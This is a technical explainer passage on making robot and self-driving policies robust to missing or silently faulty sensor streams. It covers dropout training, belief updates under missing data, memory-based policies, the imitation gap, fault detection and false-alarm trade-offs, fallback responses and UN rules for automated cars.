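| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away rubbish | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
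| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

The ordinary policy dropped sharply, from 14 successes to 2, while the targeted policy's total didn't change. Results for single tasks are much less certain. For example, the targeted policy did better at pulling out the plug when its camera input was sometimes missing, but that is probably luck.

Losing vision also made the robot's commands jump more when a new chunk arrived. The average jump rose from 0.012 to 0.039 for the ordinary policy and from 0.010 to 0.022 for the targeted policy. Dropout training therefore made the jumps smaller but didn't eliminate them.

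The benefit of choosing the stream deliberately is harder to establish. The random control also lacked the entropy term, as the researchers acknowledge, so either difference could explain its poor results. The two methods also removed each stream at different rates. While removal was active, the targeted method chose images in 51% of steps, motor currents in 45% and the instruction in 5%. At the maximum rate, it therefore removed images from about 31% of examples and the instruction from 3%, while the random method removed each stream from 20%.

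The attention shares are also weak evidence, for a similar reason. At the end of training, images received a share of 0.37 with the targeted method and 0.95 with random removal. But the entropy term directly rewards equal shares, and the shares were already 0.37 for images, 0.34 for motor currents and 0.29 for the instruction before any removal began. A network can also attend to a token without using much of its content. And in this VLA, an earlier layer mixes the image and instruction tokens, so their shares don't cleanly separate the two streams.

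The vision losses were also short. Each chunk had a 10% chance of lacking vision, so the chance that any given pair of consecutive chunks both lacked it was only 1%. The researchers did not test a camera that stays off. They also removed images the same way in testing as in training, so the results may not carry over to a frozen or black image.

### When dropout training does harm

The random control is good evidence that dropout training can harm a policy whose sensors all work. It differed from ordinary training only in the random removal, and it succeeded 4 times, compared with 14 for the ordinary policy. The missing entropy term can't explain the difference, because the ordinary policy didn't have one either. The high removal rate of 0.6 might explain it, since ModDrop removed each stream only 10% of the time and lost no accuracy, but nobody has tested this by running the robot experiment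 at several rates.

Removing streams during training is most likely to cause harm when the remaining streams can't determine the right action. Without images, a policy can't locate a zipper's tab, so it can at best learn an average movement for those examples. If the network can't fully separate examples with images from those without, some of that averaging can affect its behaviour when the cameras work. The targeted policy never grasped the tab in five attempts at closing the zipper, even with its cameras on. The researchers suggest that reduced dependence on vision may have made precise grasping harder, but they couldn't confirm it.

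Removing streams also leaves less training time for normal operation, when every sensor is present. Three sensors can be combined in seven ways that keep at least one, so if these patterns are equally likely, only one example in seven has all three sensors. In reinforcement learning, a policy with missing sensors may also crash early in each run and get little practice at the later parts of the task.

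Training with sensor dropout can cause harm that a success rate may not show. In tests of robot arms, for example, training with camera blackouts can increase unintended contact. Engineers should therefore compare policies trained with and without sensor dropout when every sensor is working, and measure collisions and contact forces as well as success.

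## Acting on memory when a stream is missing

A policy that loses its camera can still use what the camera showed earlier. If the road was clear a tenth of a second ago, it is probably clear now, but after ten seconds the old image is unreliable. Dropout training alone can't teach a policy to use old readings if the network receives only current ones. The policy also needs a memory, and probability theory specifies precisely what it should remember.

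### Adding a mask to the decision problem

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step the world is in some state s, the policy takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The policy earns a reward that depends on s and a. It observes the state only indirectly, through a reading o that occurs with probability P(o | s).

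*Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) builds missing data into this model. Each feature of the state reaches the policy either correctly or as a blank, and an availability mask records which features arrived. If a car measures the distance to an obstacle and its own speed, and the distance goes missing, the policy receives (blank, 12 m/s) with the mask (0, 1). Because every value that arrives is correct, the model covers flagged faults but not silent ones. To represent a sensor that stays dead, the state must also include whether the sensor works.

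One reading doesn't determine the state, so the best action can depend on the whole history of readings and actions. The policy only has to store a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given that history.

### Updating the belief with and without a reading

The update has two steps. The first predicts how the world has changed since the last step:

predicted belief in s′ = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s), summed over all states s

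The second corrects the prediction with the new reading, using Bayes' rule:

new belief in s′ = P(o | s′) × (predicted belief in s′) / (the same product summed over all states)

When the reading is missing, and its absence is unrelated to the state, the policy skips the second step and keeps the prediction.

Suppose an obstacle appears on a clear path with probability 0.05 per step, and an obstacle that is already there leaves with probability 0.10. If b is the belief that the path is blocked, the prediction is

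0.05 × (1 − b) + 0.90 × b = 0.05 + 0.85b

| Steps without a reading | Belief in an obstacle, path last seen clear | Belief in an obstacle, path last seen blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.0925 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.268 | 0.465 |
| Very many | 0.333 | 0.333 |

A controller that fills the gap with the last value stays in the top row for as long as the gap lasts. The car would drive on as if it had just seen a clear road, or keep waiting for an obstacle that has probably gone. In both cases, the correct probability that the path is blocked moves towards one third, the fraction of time it is blocked in the long run.

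The best action changes as the car drives blind, even if nothing happens except that time passes. Suppose slowing down carries a penalty of 1 and hitting an obstacle a penalty of 10. The expected penalty for driving on is then 10b, where b is the probability of hitting an obstacle. This is 0.5 after one blind step, 0.925 after two and 1.29 after three, so the car should slow down at the third step. This calculation looks only one step ahead and assumes that slowing down prevents the collision.

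When the sensor recovers, the correction step resumes. Suppose the sensor detects 90% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 5% of clear paths. If it reports an obstacle after three blind steps, the belief rises from 0.129 to 0.73. If it reports a clear path, the belief falls to 0.015.

### When a missing reading is itself evidence

The prediction-only rule fails if the scene affects whether a reading arrives. Suppose the obstacle is a lorry whose spray often blinds the camera, so that the reading is missing 90% of the time when the lorry is there and 50% of the time when the road is clear. Wendland and colleagues use the same two probabilities in one of their examples. After one blank, Bayes' rule gives

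0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.087

| Blanks in a row | Belief if the loss is unrelated to the scene | Belief if the lorry makes a blank more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.0925 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.339 |
| Very many | 0.333 | 0.872 |

With the same penalties as before, the car should now slow down at the second blank. A policy that treats every loss as random is overconfident, and its error grows as the blanks continue.

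If a blank is equally likely in both states, the two probabilities in the formula cancel out. Wendland and colleagues prove that this also happens whenever the loss is "missing at random" in Rubin's sense, meaning that the chance of loss depends only on the data that were observed. A policy can then keep a correct belief without using its sensors' failure rate. Choosing the best action still requires that rate, because waiting for another reading is only worthwhile if one is likely to arrive.

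They also give algorithms that learn the failure probabilities from logged runs, with guarantees on the resulting policy. The algorithms assume that the transition probabilities are already known, and the guarantees don't cover cases like the lorry, where a feature's value affects whether it goes missing. An engineer would need other evidence for those cases, such as recordings from a second sensor that spray doesn't blind.

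### BI-PPO: a learned version of predict and correct

An exact belief needs a probability for every state, which is quickly impractical. Twenty objects that may each be present or absent already give more than a million combinations. Learned policies therefore use approximations:

- A recurrent network keeps a vector of fixed size and updates it from each new reading.
- A transformer keeps a window of past readings and attends to the useful ones, but loses anything older than the window.
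- A learned world model predicts the next state from the current estimate and the action, then corrects the prediction when a reading arrives.

The first two learn whatever summary reduces the training loss, and that summary need not behave like a probability. In 2026, researchers compared several sequence models under lasting sensor faults, but the basic designs are older.

Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, took the third route. Their method, BI-PPO, adds a belief to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It approximates the belief by a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance, or a covariance matrix when the state has several features. A neural network predicts the new mean and variance from the previous mean and the last action. For a single feature, the correction averages the prediction and the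 reading with weights proportional to one over their variances, as in the camera and lidar example. If the reading is missing, its weight is 0 and the prediction is left unchanged. With several features, a reading of one can also correct the estimate of another. For example, a position further ahead than predicted suggests that the missing speed was also higher than predicted.

The policy receives the variance as well as the mean, so in principle it could learn to be more careful when the variance is large. But the prediction uses only the previous mean, not the previous variance. If a position carries over from one step to the next and each step adds a variance of 4, ten blind steps should raise the variance by 40. In BI-PPO, if the network outputs 4 at every step, the variance stays at 4. This design therefore largely lacks the growing uncertainty that made slowing down the better choice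 in the obstacle example.

Wang and colleagues tested BI-PPO on eight simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged body run. Each number in the observation could go missing at each step, with a probability capped at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Filling gaps with the last value worked poorly as more readings went missing. Recurrent policies did better than a method that predicted a single value for each gap, but much worse than BI-PPO, despite training for ten times as many steps. No method balanced a double pendulum well when many readings were missing, perhaps because every number in that task matters.

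These gaps were short. Even at the highest rate, the chance that a given reading was missing three times in a row was at most 2.7%, so the problem with the variance had few chances to appear. BI-PPO was also slower, averaging 5.1 seconds per episode compared with 2.7 for the alternatives that Wang and colleagues timed. They left to future work the case where sensors suddenly return completely wrong values.

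### MEMBOT: memory for a robot arm

Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, trained a memory for simulated robot arms. In their tests the whole observation disappears at random, including the arm's own joint readings, and the policy receives

mask × observation + (1 − mask) × 0

The observation has 39 numbers, and a working robot almost never produces 39 zeros, so the zeros double as a mask. One version of the memory uses an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. The other is a simpler state-space model, with the update

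h_new = tanh(W_h × h_old + W_o × observation + bias)

When the observation is all zeros, the middle term vanishes and the memory evolves from its old value alone, much like a prediction-only step.

The network first learns from demonstrations to copy the expert's action and to reconstruct the observation from its memory. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the memory and the policy on each task. The table shows success rates by the share of observations that arrive.

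| Task and policy | 50% arrive | 70% arrive | 80% arrive | All arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate, state-space memory | 9% | 24% | 45% | 95% |
| Slide a plate, LSTM | 4.6% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 51.2% |
| Slide a plate, no memory | 1.0% | 13.4% | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Press a handle, state-space memory | 7% | 34% | 62% | 82% |
| Press a handle, LSTM | 3.2% | 18.5% | 28.1% | 47.9% |
| Press a handle, no memory | 1.0% | 11.3% | 20.4% | 39.3% |
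| Close a drawer, state-space memory | 62% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| Close a drawer, LSTM | 65.8% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| Close a drawer, no memory | 37.3% | 47.4% | 54.5% | 63.5% |

With half the observations missing, both versions of MEMBOT kept at least 90% of their peak performance on the drawer task but less than 10% on the plate and handle tasks. Noronha and Liang write that MEMBOT keeps 65–80% under this condition, but the table doesn't support that as a general claim.

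The state-space policy also did about twice as well as the policy without memory on the plate and the handle when nothing was missing, so its higher scores under loss don't come entirely from bridging gaps. Retention separates the two effects. With 80% of observations arriving, the state-space policy's retention was 0.47 on the plate and 0.76 on the handle, compared with 0.51 and 0.52 for the policy without memory. At that rate, memory helped bridge the gaps on the handle but not on the plate.

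### A gate for terrain readings

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration of a learned belief on real hardware in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, with a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Lidar or depth cameras supply a map of ground heights, which lets the robot lift its feet before it reaches a step. But tall grass looks like solid ground on the map, and snow or a shiny floor can leave the map empty or wrong.

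Training used a teacher and a student, as MSTA's did. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning with exact terrain heights and hidden facts such as the friction under each foot, and the student copied it from proprioception and corrupted heights. At each step, the student does the following:

1. An encoder turns 208 heights around the feet into a vector l of 96 features.
2. A recurrent network combines proprioception, l and its memory h into a first estimate: b′, h_new = RNN(proprioception, l, h).
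3. A small network g_a computes a gate with 96 values between 0 and 1: α = σ(g_a(b′)), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into that range.
4. The belief adds the gated features to a processed version of the first estimate: b = g_b(b′) + α × l, multiplying feature by feature.
5. The final layers compute the action from b and proprioception.

A terrain feature of 0.8 contributes 0.72 to the belief when its gate is 0.9, but only 0.04 when the gate falls to 0.05. The gate doesn't block bad readings completely, because they also enter the recurrent network in step 2, which has to learn to discount them.

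The training loss is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions, plus half the squared error in reconstructing the true terrain and other hidden facts from b. The student acts, and the teacher labels the states the student reaches, as in DAgger. The heights have ordinary noise 60% of the time, large offsets 30%, and noise strong enough to make them useless 10%.

The student gets no availability mask, and on the real robot the software fills gaps in the map with random values, so the policy has to recognise the loss from the data. This is a harder test than in most work on dropout training, where faults are flagged. However, training did not include a frozen map.

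Miki and colleagues covered the real robot's sensors and had it climb and descend two stairs. On the way up, its foot hit the first riser, the estimated terrain height rose, and the robot changed its gait and climbed. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. It also recovered after stepping on a foam block that looked solid and after bumping into a transparent one. These demonstrations did not include success rates. In outdoor use, the robot completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling.

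Losing terrain sensing should still make the robot slower and less able to climb. With its sensors working, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm and walked at 1.2 m/s. An earlier controller that used only proprioception began to fail at 20 cm steps and reached 0.6 m/s.

Tests in simulation suggest that the gate mainly helps when the terrain readings are good. Averaged over the ten terrain types that Miki and colleagues tested, the gate reduced the difference between the student's and the teacher's actions by about 12% with small noise and 4% with large noise. Memory mattered more than the gate, as versions without a recurrent network failed to reconstruct the hidden facts.

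### Bipeds and humanoids

van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei (2023), in *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain*, moved this belief encoder to a simulated Cassie, the two-legged robot that Peri and colleagues later used. Their student learned from a million steps of the teacher's walking, without the extra labels that DAgger provides. Their experiments used terrain readings with ordinary noise, so they don't establish what happens when the readings disappear.

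Two-legged robots tolerate perception errors less well than four-legged robots. *Now You See That* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, explains that four-legged robots have some tolerance because they are statically stable. Small errors in a two-legged robot's estimated position build up in the terrain map, causing misplaced steps and falls, especially on stairs or when running.

The belief encoder introduced in 2022 had not become standard on humanoids by 2026. *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026) describes a robot whose performance can fall substantially when its lidar map degrades, and lists a belief encoder as future work. *CAP* (2026) goes further than the original gate. It trains the perception module to clean up partly corrupted depth images, and the policy shifts gradually towards blind walking as the images get worse. Systems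 that switch between a sighted policy and a blind one discard a partly corrupted image, even though it may still show the next step.

In *TAGA* (2026), a humanoid learns where to look. The robot can then look again instead of relying on an old reading, which none of the memories above allow.

### What sighted demonstrations leave out

Miki and colleagues report that when the ground beyond an edge is hidden, their policy acts as if the ground continues, so the robot may step off and fall. They suggest that an explicit estimate of uncertainty might let the robot probe the ground with a foot. The training method may also explain the failure, because the teacher is always given the edge's location and never needs to probe, so the student has no example of probing to copy.

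Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. They prove that a student with enough capacity, trained to match the teacher's action probabilities, learns

student's action probabilities given o = average of the teacher's action probabilities over all states that look like o

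In one example, the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor, and the student can see only nearby squares. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left or right equally often, so a student that imitates it moves at random until an end comes into view. If reaching that point takes 9 steps in a straight line, it takes 81 on average with random movement. A better policy would pick either direction and turn back if necessary, but the student can't learn this from a teacher that never turns back.

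Dropout training with a sighted expert produces the same averaging. In the obstacle example, the expert slows down only when an obstacle is there. After three blind steps the belief is 0.129, so the student learns to slow down 12.9% of the time. Its expected cost is 0.129 × 1 + 0.871 × 0.129 × 10, or about 1.25, compared with 1 for always slowing down. After a long blind period the student's expected cost rises to about 2.6. Even a perfect belief doesn't fix this, because the imitation loss doesn't account for the cost of a collision.

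Memory narrows the gap between the policy and the expert. Just after a loss, the policy can use its memory of whether the path was clear to match the expert closely, but the mismatch grows as that memory goes out of date. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, and neither does DAgger, because the expert who labels the new states can still see. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that the exploratory behaviour the policy needs never appears in the demonstrations.

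### Learning from rewards, or from a teacher who can't see either

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because its rewards can include the cost of a collision. A policy that practises without its camera can discover that slowing down pays. Weihs and colleagues combine the two kinds of learning with the loss

w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement learning loss

where w is between 0 and 1 and varies from state to state. They train an extra policy purely by imitation, using only what the student sees. Where it can reproduce the teacher's action, w is near 1. Where it can't, w is near 0 and rewards take over. For a robot with an unreliable camera, this would mean copying the expert while the camera works and learning from rewards when its loss makes the expert impossible to follow.

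The alternative is to change the teacher so that it can act only on information the student also has. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) do this with two encoders, which turn the teacher's and the student's observations into vectors. Training pulls vectors from the same moment together and pushes those from different moments apart. Information that only the teacher has doesn't help with this matching, so the teacher's vectors tend to leave it out. The teacher learns its task by reinforcement learning on these vectors, and the student then runs the same policy on its own vectors.

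One of the tests, TunnelVision, is a grid with hidden obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring squares, while the student sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see more. In Corners, only the teacher knows which corner is the target. CollectHealth is a navigation task in a 3D room.

| Student's success rate | TunnelVision | Corners | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's recorded actions | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
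| DAgger | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed imitation target | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning from the student's view | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's observations, all the imitation methods matched or came close to the teacher, which is good evidence that missing information had caused the failures. The third row shows the risk of simply adding rewards to imitation, since a constant pull towards the sighted teacher can be worse than having no teacher. Private information also has to stay blocked during reinforcement learning. When the researchers let the reinforcement learning updates change the encoders, the information leaked back in and the success rate in TunnelVision fell to 0.18.

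In these tasks the student lacked the same information throughout each run, so they don't test a sensor that fails partway through. To apply the idea to sensor loss, an engineer would remove the stream from the teacher whenever the student loses it. The teacher also needs a memory, or it will learn to act without using what it observed of the road before the loss.

A human teacher can be deprived of a sensor stream in the same way. If the operator of a robot arm sees only the robot's camera images, and the software blanks them at random during some demonstrations, the recordings will show how a person slows down, feels for contact or stops when the images disappear. This method needs no simulator and is practical for policies such as VLAs that learn mainly from demonstrations. The operator must not see the arm directly, or the demonstrations will again contain actions that the policy can't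 work out from its own readings.

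## Recognising a faulty stream and deciding what to do

Masking a lost stream, bypassing the fusion step and carrying a belief forward without a reading all require a signal that the stream has failed. Without that signal, the policy processes the bad data as a normal reading. A policy that handles flagged loss well can therefore still fail when a fault goes unreported.

In the obstacle example from the discussion of memory, a frozen camera is worse than no camera. Suppose the camera last showed a clear road and then fails. If the software flags the loss, the belief that an obstacle is there rises to 0.129 after three steps, and the car slows down. If the camera freezes silently, the policy receives "clear" at every step and applies Bayes' rule as if each repeat were new evidence. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, the belief settles at about 0.006 and the car never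 slows down.

Dropout training with an availability mask doesn't protect against silent faults. The policy learns to rely on a stream whenever its mask value is 1, and the value stays at 1 during such a fault.

### Signals that a stream is bad

The simplest checks need no learning. If the capture time stops advancing, the stream has frozen. Software can also compare each image with the one before. Electronic noise changes some pixels of a real camera's raw image even when the scene is still, so two identical images suggest a fault. This check may not work in a simulator, where a still scene can produce the same image twice without any fault.

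Comparing streams catches some faults that these checks miss. In the earlier example, the camera's distance error had a variance of 4 and the lidar's a variance of 1, so the difference between their readings has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2 m. Suppose the software raises an alarm when the difference exceeds three standard deviations, or 6.7 m. If the obstacle is at 20 m and the lidar returns zero, the alarm comes at once. If the lidar freezes at 20 m, the two readings agree at first, and on average the difference doesn't reach 6.7 m until the car is 13.3 m from the obstacle.

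Disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is faulty, but a third measurement can help. If the wheels are turning and the image isn't changing, the camera is probably at fault. Working sensors can also disagree, as when a lidar gets almost no points from a wet black car that the camera shows clearly. If fog hides an obstacle from both sensors, both may show a clear road.

A network can also predict its own uncertainty, usually by outputting a variance with each estimate. But it learns that variance from its training data, so the variance may not be large for an unfamiliar fault. Some uncertainty estimates also saturate, or stop rising, when a stream disappears completely.

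Reconstruction error is a fourth signal. A network compresses a reading into a short vector and then rebuilds the reading from that vector. After training on normal data, it usually rebuilds normal readings well and strange ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version suggests a fault.

### Detect, Reject, Correct

*Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) used reconstruction error to find a corrupted stream without a flag identifying it. A simulated arm with seven joints had to push a square peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. The inputs were colour and depth images from one fixed camera, the last 32 readings from a force/torque sensor at the wrist, and the position and velocity of the hand.

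Their system is a latent-variable model. A latent variable is a quantity that the model infers and no sensor measures directly, in this case a vector z of 128 numbers that summarises the situation. The model works as follows:

1. A separate encoder turns each stream into a Gaussian distribution over z, with a mean and a variance for each number.
2. The model multiplies these distributions together, along with a fixed "prior" distribution. The mean of the product is an average weighted by one over each variance, the same rule that combined the camera and the lidar.
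3. Decoders rebuild the colour image, the depth image and the forces from z. Other decoders predict how the image will move, where the hand will be next, whether it will be in contact, and whether the inputs belong to the same moment.

The model can leave out a stream by omitting its distribution from the product, so it needs no filler, but z still changes. Suppose two streams each give a mean of 3 for one of the numbers in z, the prior's mean is 0, and all three variances are 1. The combined mean is (3 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 2. Without one of the streams it is (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5, so a policy that learned to act on 2 receives 1.5 for the same scene.

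Lee and colleagues therefore removed the colour, depth or force stream at each training step, computed the resulting vector z′, and added the squared distance between z and z′ to the loss. They then froze the model and trained a policy on z by reinforcement learning. The policy was never trained with a stream missing, so it depends on z′ staying close to z.

When the robot runs, the three parts of the title happen in order:

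1. **Detect.** The model rebuilds each stream and compares the error with a threshold for that stream. A bad colour image can distort z and so raise the depth error too. If several streams exceed their thresholds, the model picks the one whose error is the most standard deviations above its training average. An image error 5 standard deviations above average would outrank a depth error 3 above.
2. **Reject.** The model leaves that stream out of the product.
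3. **Correct.** It computes z′ from the remaining streams, and the policy acts on z′.

In the tests, Lee and colleagues put black boxes on the colour images, rotated the images or changed the lighting. They blocked or rotated the depth images, and set the force readings to zero or added noise to them. The training data contained none of these faults, but the researchers chose the detection thresholds using corrupted validation data.

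With clean inputs, the full model succeeded in 96.7% of trials and a version without the distance term in 99.3%. The table shows success rates when one stream was corrupted, averaged over three policies with 50 trials each.

| Corrupted stream | Full model, fault ignored | Full model, stream rejected | No distance term, fault ignored | No distance term, stream rejected | Model without force, stream rejected |
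|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 29.3% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |
| Depth | 0.7% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 44.7% |
| Force | 81.3% | 78.0% | 22.0% | 30.0% | not applicable |

Rejecting a corrupted depth image raised the full model's success rate from almost zero to 82%. In the version without the distance term, rejecting a bad colour image lowered the success rate from 28% to 0.7%. That version still detected the faults well, but it failed afterwards because the policy received a z′ unlike anything in its training. Removing a bad stream can do more harm than leaving it in if the rest of the system can't work without it.

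The last column shows how much the force readings contribute. When depth was bad, a model with force readings succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 44.7% for one without them. When colour was bad, the difference was only 2 percentage points, probably because depth made up for most of the missing colour. Rejecting bad force readings seemed to lower success slightly, but the difference was 5 trials out of 150 and could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy may not use force readings while vision works.

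Lee and colleagues corrupted only one stream at a time, but colour and depth came from the same camera, so a loose cable would probably remove both. They also assumed that proprioception always worked and did not test frozen images. A frozen image still looks normal, so the model may reconstruct it well, and the error would rise only if the other streams moved z far enough from values that fit the image.

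Later detectors such as ReliFusion, RAF and MoME add graded reliability scores or assess different parts of the scene separately. But any detector trained on particular faults may miss others.

### False alarms and delay

Lee and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random corrupted reading has a larger error than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full model scored 1.00 for depth, 0.98 for colour and 0.97 for force. These scores are high, but AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms at the chosen threshold, which matters a lot when a detector runs all day.

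Suppose a detector checks a working camera ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the camera fails once in 1,000 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each real failure.

The usual remedy is to act only after several consecutive alarms. If false alarms are independent, requiring two in a row reduces the rate to 36,000 × (1/10,000)² per hour, or about one every 2,800 hours. But low sun that causes a false alarm in one check will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. The table compares independent false alarms with a case in which each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another. It counts every check that completes a run of the required length.

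| Consecutive alarms required | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, 50% chance of a repeat | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 s | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 | 0.00036 | 1.8 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 3 | 0.000000036 | 0.9 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| 5 | Practically 0 | 0.23 | 0.4 s | 5.6 m | 11.1 m |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 0.007 | 0.9 s | 12.5 m | 25.0 m |

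An engineer who assumed that false alarms were independent would choose a threshold of two alarms and expect one mistake in several months of continuous driving. If false alarms tended to persist, the car would make almost two mistakes an hour. Measuring how long false alarms last on recorded drives is therefore as important as counting them.

The delays in the table also assume that the detector catches a real fault at every check. If it catches the fault only 90% of the time, each miss restarts the count, and getting ten alarms in a row takes an average of 1.8 seconds after the first check, or 49 m at 100 km/h. Requiring eight alarms in the last ten checks, for example, avoids these restarts but causes more false alarms.

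### Choosing a response

After detecting a fault, the system can respond in several ways.

| Response | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without the stream | Enough information in the other streams, and a policy trained to use it | Only the lost sensor could have shown a hazard |
| Replace the stream with an estimate | A model or stored data from which to estimate it | The estimate looks normal and is wrong |
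| Slow down | A machine that is stable and safe at low speed | Traffic behind may not expect it |
| Stop | A safe place or posture | The car blocks a lane, or the robot keeps pressing on something |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is ready, and time for them to react | The person responds late or not at all |

A controller can also combine these responses. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes a car ease off for a second, but is dangerous if it stops the car on a motorway. The car can therefore slow down slightly after one or two alarms and wait for stronger evidence before it stops.

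How much to slow down depends on how far away the remaining sensors can reliably detect obstacles. Suppose a car has lost its lidar and its camera reliably detects obstacles up to 40 m away. If the car takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs v + v²/8 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. It can therefore stop within 40 m from speeds up to 14.3 m/s, or about 52 km/h. At 100 km/h it would need 124 m.

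### Replacing a camera with stored features

Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*, fill in a missing camera's features from a library of demonstrations. Each suite of simulated LIBERO tasks that they used has 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks. For each demonstration, a frozen pretrained network called CLIP turns the scene camera's images, the wrist camera's images and the written instruction into 512 numbers apiece. If a camera is missing, the method, RL4IL, works like this:

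1. It searches the library for demonstrations that resemble the present situation in the streams that still work.
2. A ranking network scores the candidates. Its training rewarded it for choosing demonstrations whose features for the missing camera were close to the true ones.
3. An attention layer combines the features of up to 32 top candidates into an estimate for the missing camera.
4. With the gap filled, the method picks the most relevant demonstration and replays its recorded actions.

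| Task group | No scene camera, RL4IL | No scene camera, best alternative | No wrist camera, RL4IL | No wrist camera, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 70.0% | 8.4% | 70.5% | 20.0% |
| Object | 73.3% | 29.5% | 67.7% | 22.6% |
| Spatial | 54.0% | 14.4% | 44.1% | 11.2% |

RL4IL did far better than the five imitation-learning methods in the comparison, though its reported success rates vary by about 20 points either way. GridS did better on the Spatial tasks with the scene camera masked, but it used a different policy and test procedure.

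The result is also narrower than "robust to a missing camera" suggests. RL4IL uses sensor data only at the start, to choose a recording, and then replays its actions. If someone moved the cup halfway through, the robot would reach for the old place even with both cameras working. The test therefore measures whether the method can pick a suitable recording, and the instruction, which is never missing, may alone narrow the choice to the right task. A comparison with replaying a random demonstration of the right task would show how much the estimated camera features add, but Ismkhan and Bouchahcia don't report one. They also give no success rates with both cameras working, so readers can't compute the retention.

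RL4IL assumes that the missing camera has already been identified, so it would need a separate detector for silent faults. It also doesn't check whether its estimate for the missing camera is right while the robot runs. Because the estimate comes from real demonstrations, a wrong estimate will look normal to a detector that searches for unusual data. Modules that replace faulty visual embeddings inside a VLA carry the same risk.

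An estimate can't contain anything that only the lost camera could have shown. Suppose 100 stored driving scenes match a car's remaining readings, and an obstacle blocks the road in 20 of them. The most typical match shows a clear road, so a system that fills in that scene will drive on. With the earlier penalties of 1 for slowing down and 10 for a collision, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the car should slow down. The system needs the 20% chance of an obstacle to make that choice, and it loses this information when it keeps only one of the matching scenes.

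Averaging the scenes doesn't solve the problem either, for the same reason that averaging commands to steer left and right around an obstacle sends a car straight at it. Lee and colleagues' z′ has the same weakness because it is also trained to minimise a squared distance.

A safer design keeps several candidate estimates of the missing stream and checks whether they lead to the same action. If they do, the missing information probably doesn't matter at that moment; otherwise, the machine can slow down or stop. The policy should still receive a mask value of 0 for the estimated stream, so that it can rely on the estimate less than it would on a measurement.

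### What the rules for automated cars require

Regulators limit how a car may respond to a faulty stream. A Level 3 system drives by itself under certain conditions but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system has to reach a safe state without that person's help.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires an active system to manage all situations, including failures, according to its introduction as reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service. The system must hand over to the driver safely and be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for minimal-risk manoeuvres, according to *UN R157* (2021), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. In a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the car acts by itself to reduce the danger when normal driving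 can't continue.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The rules call the state the car should reach a "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a car must reach this condition but not how. The car is expected to end at a full stop with the parking brake on, and how it gets there depends on the situation and on what the system can still do.

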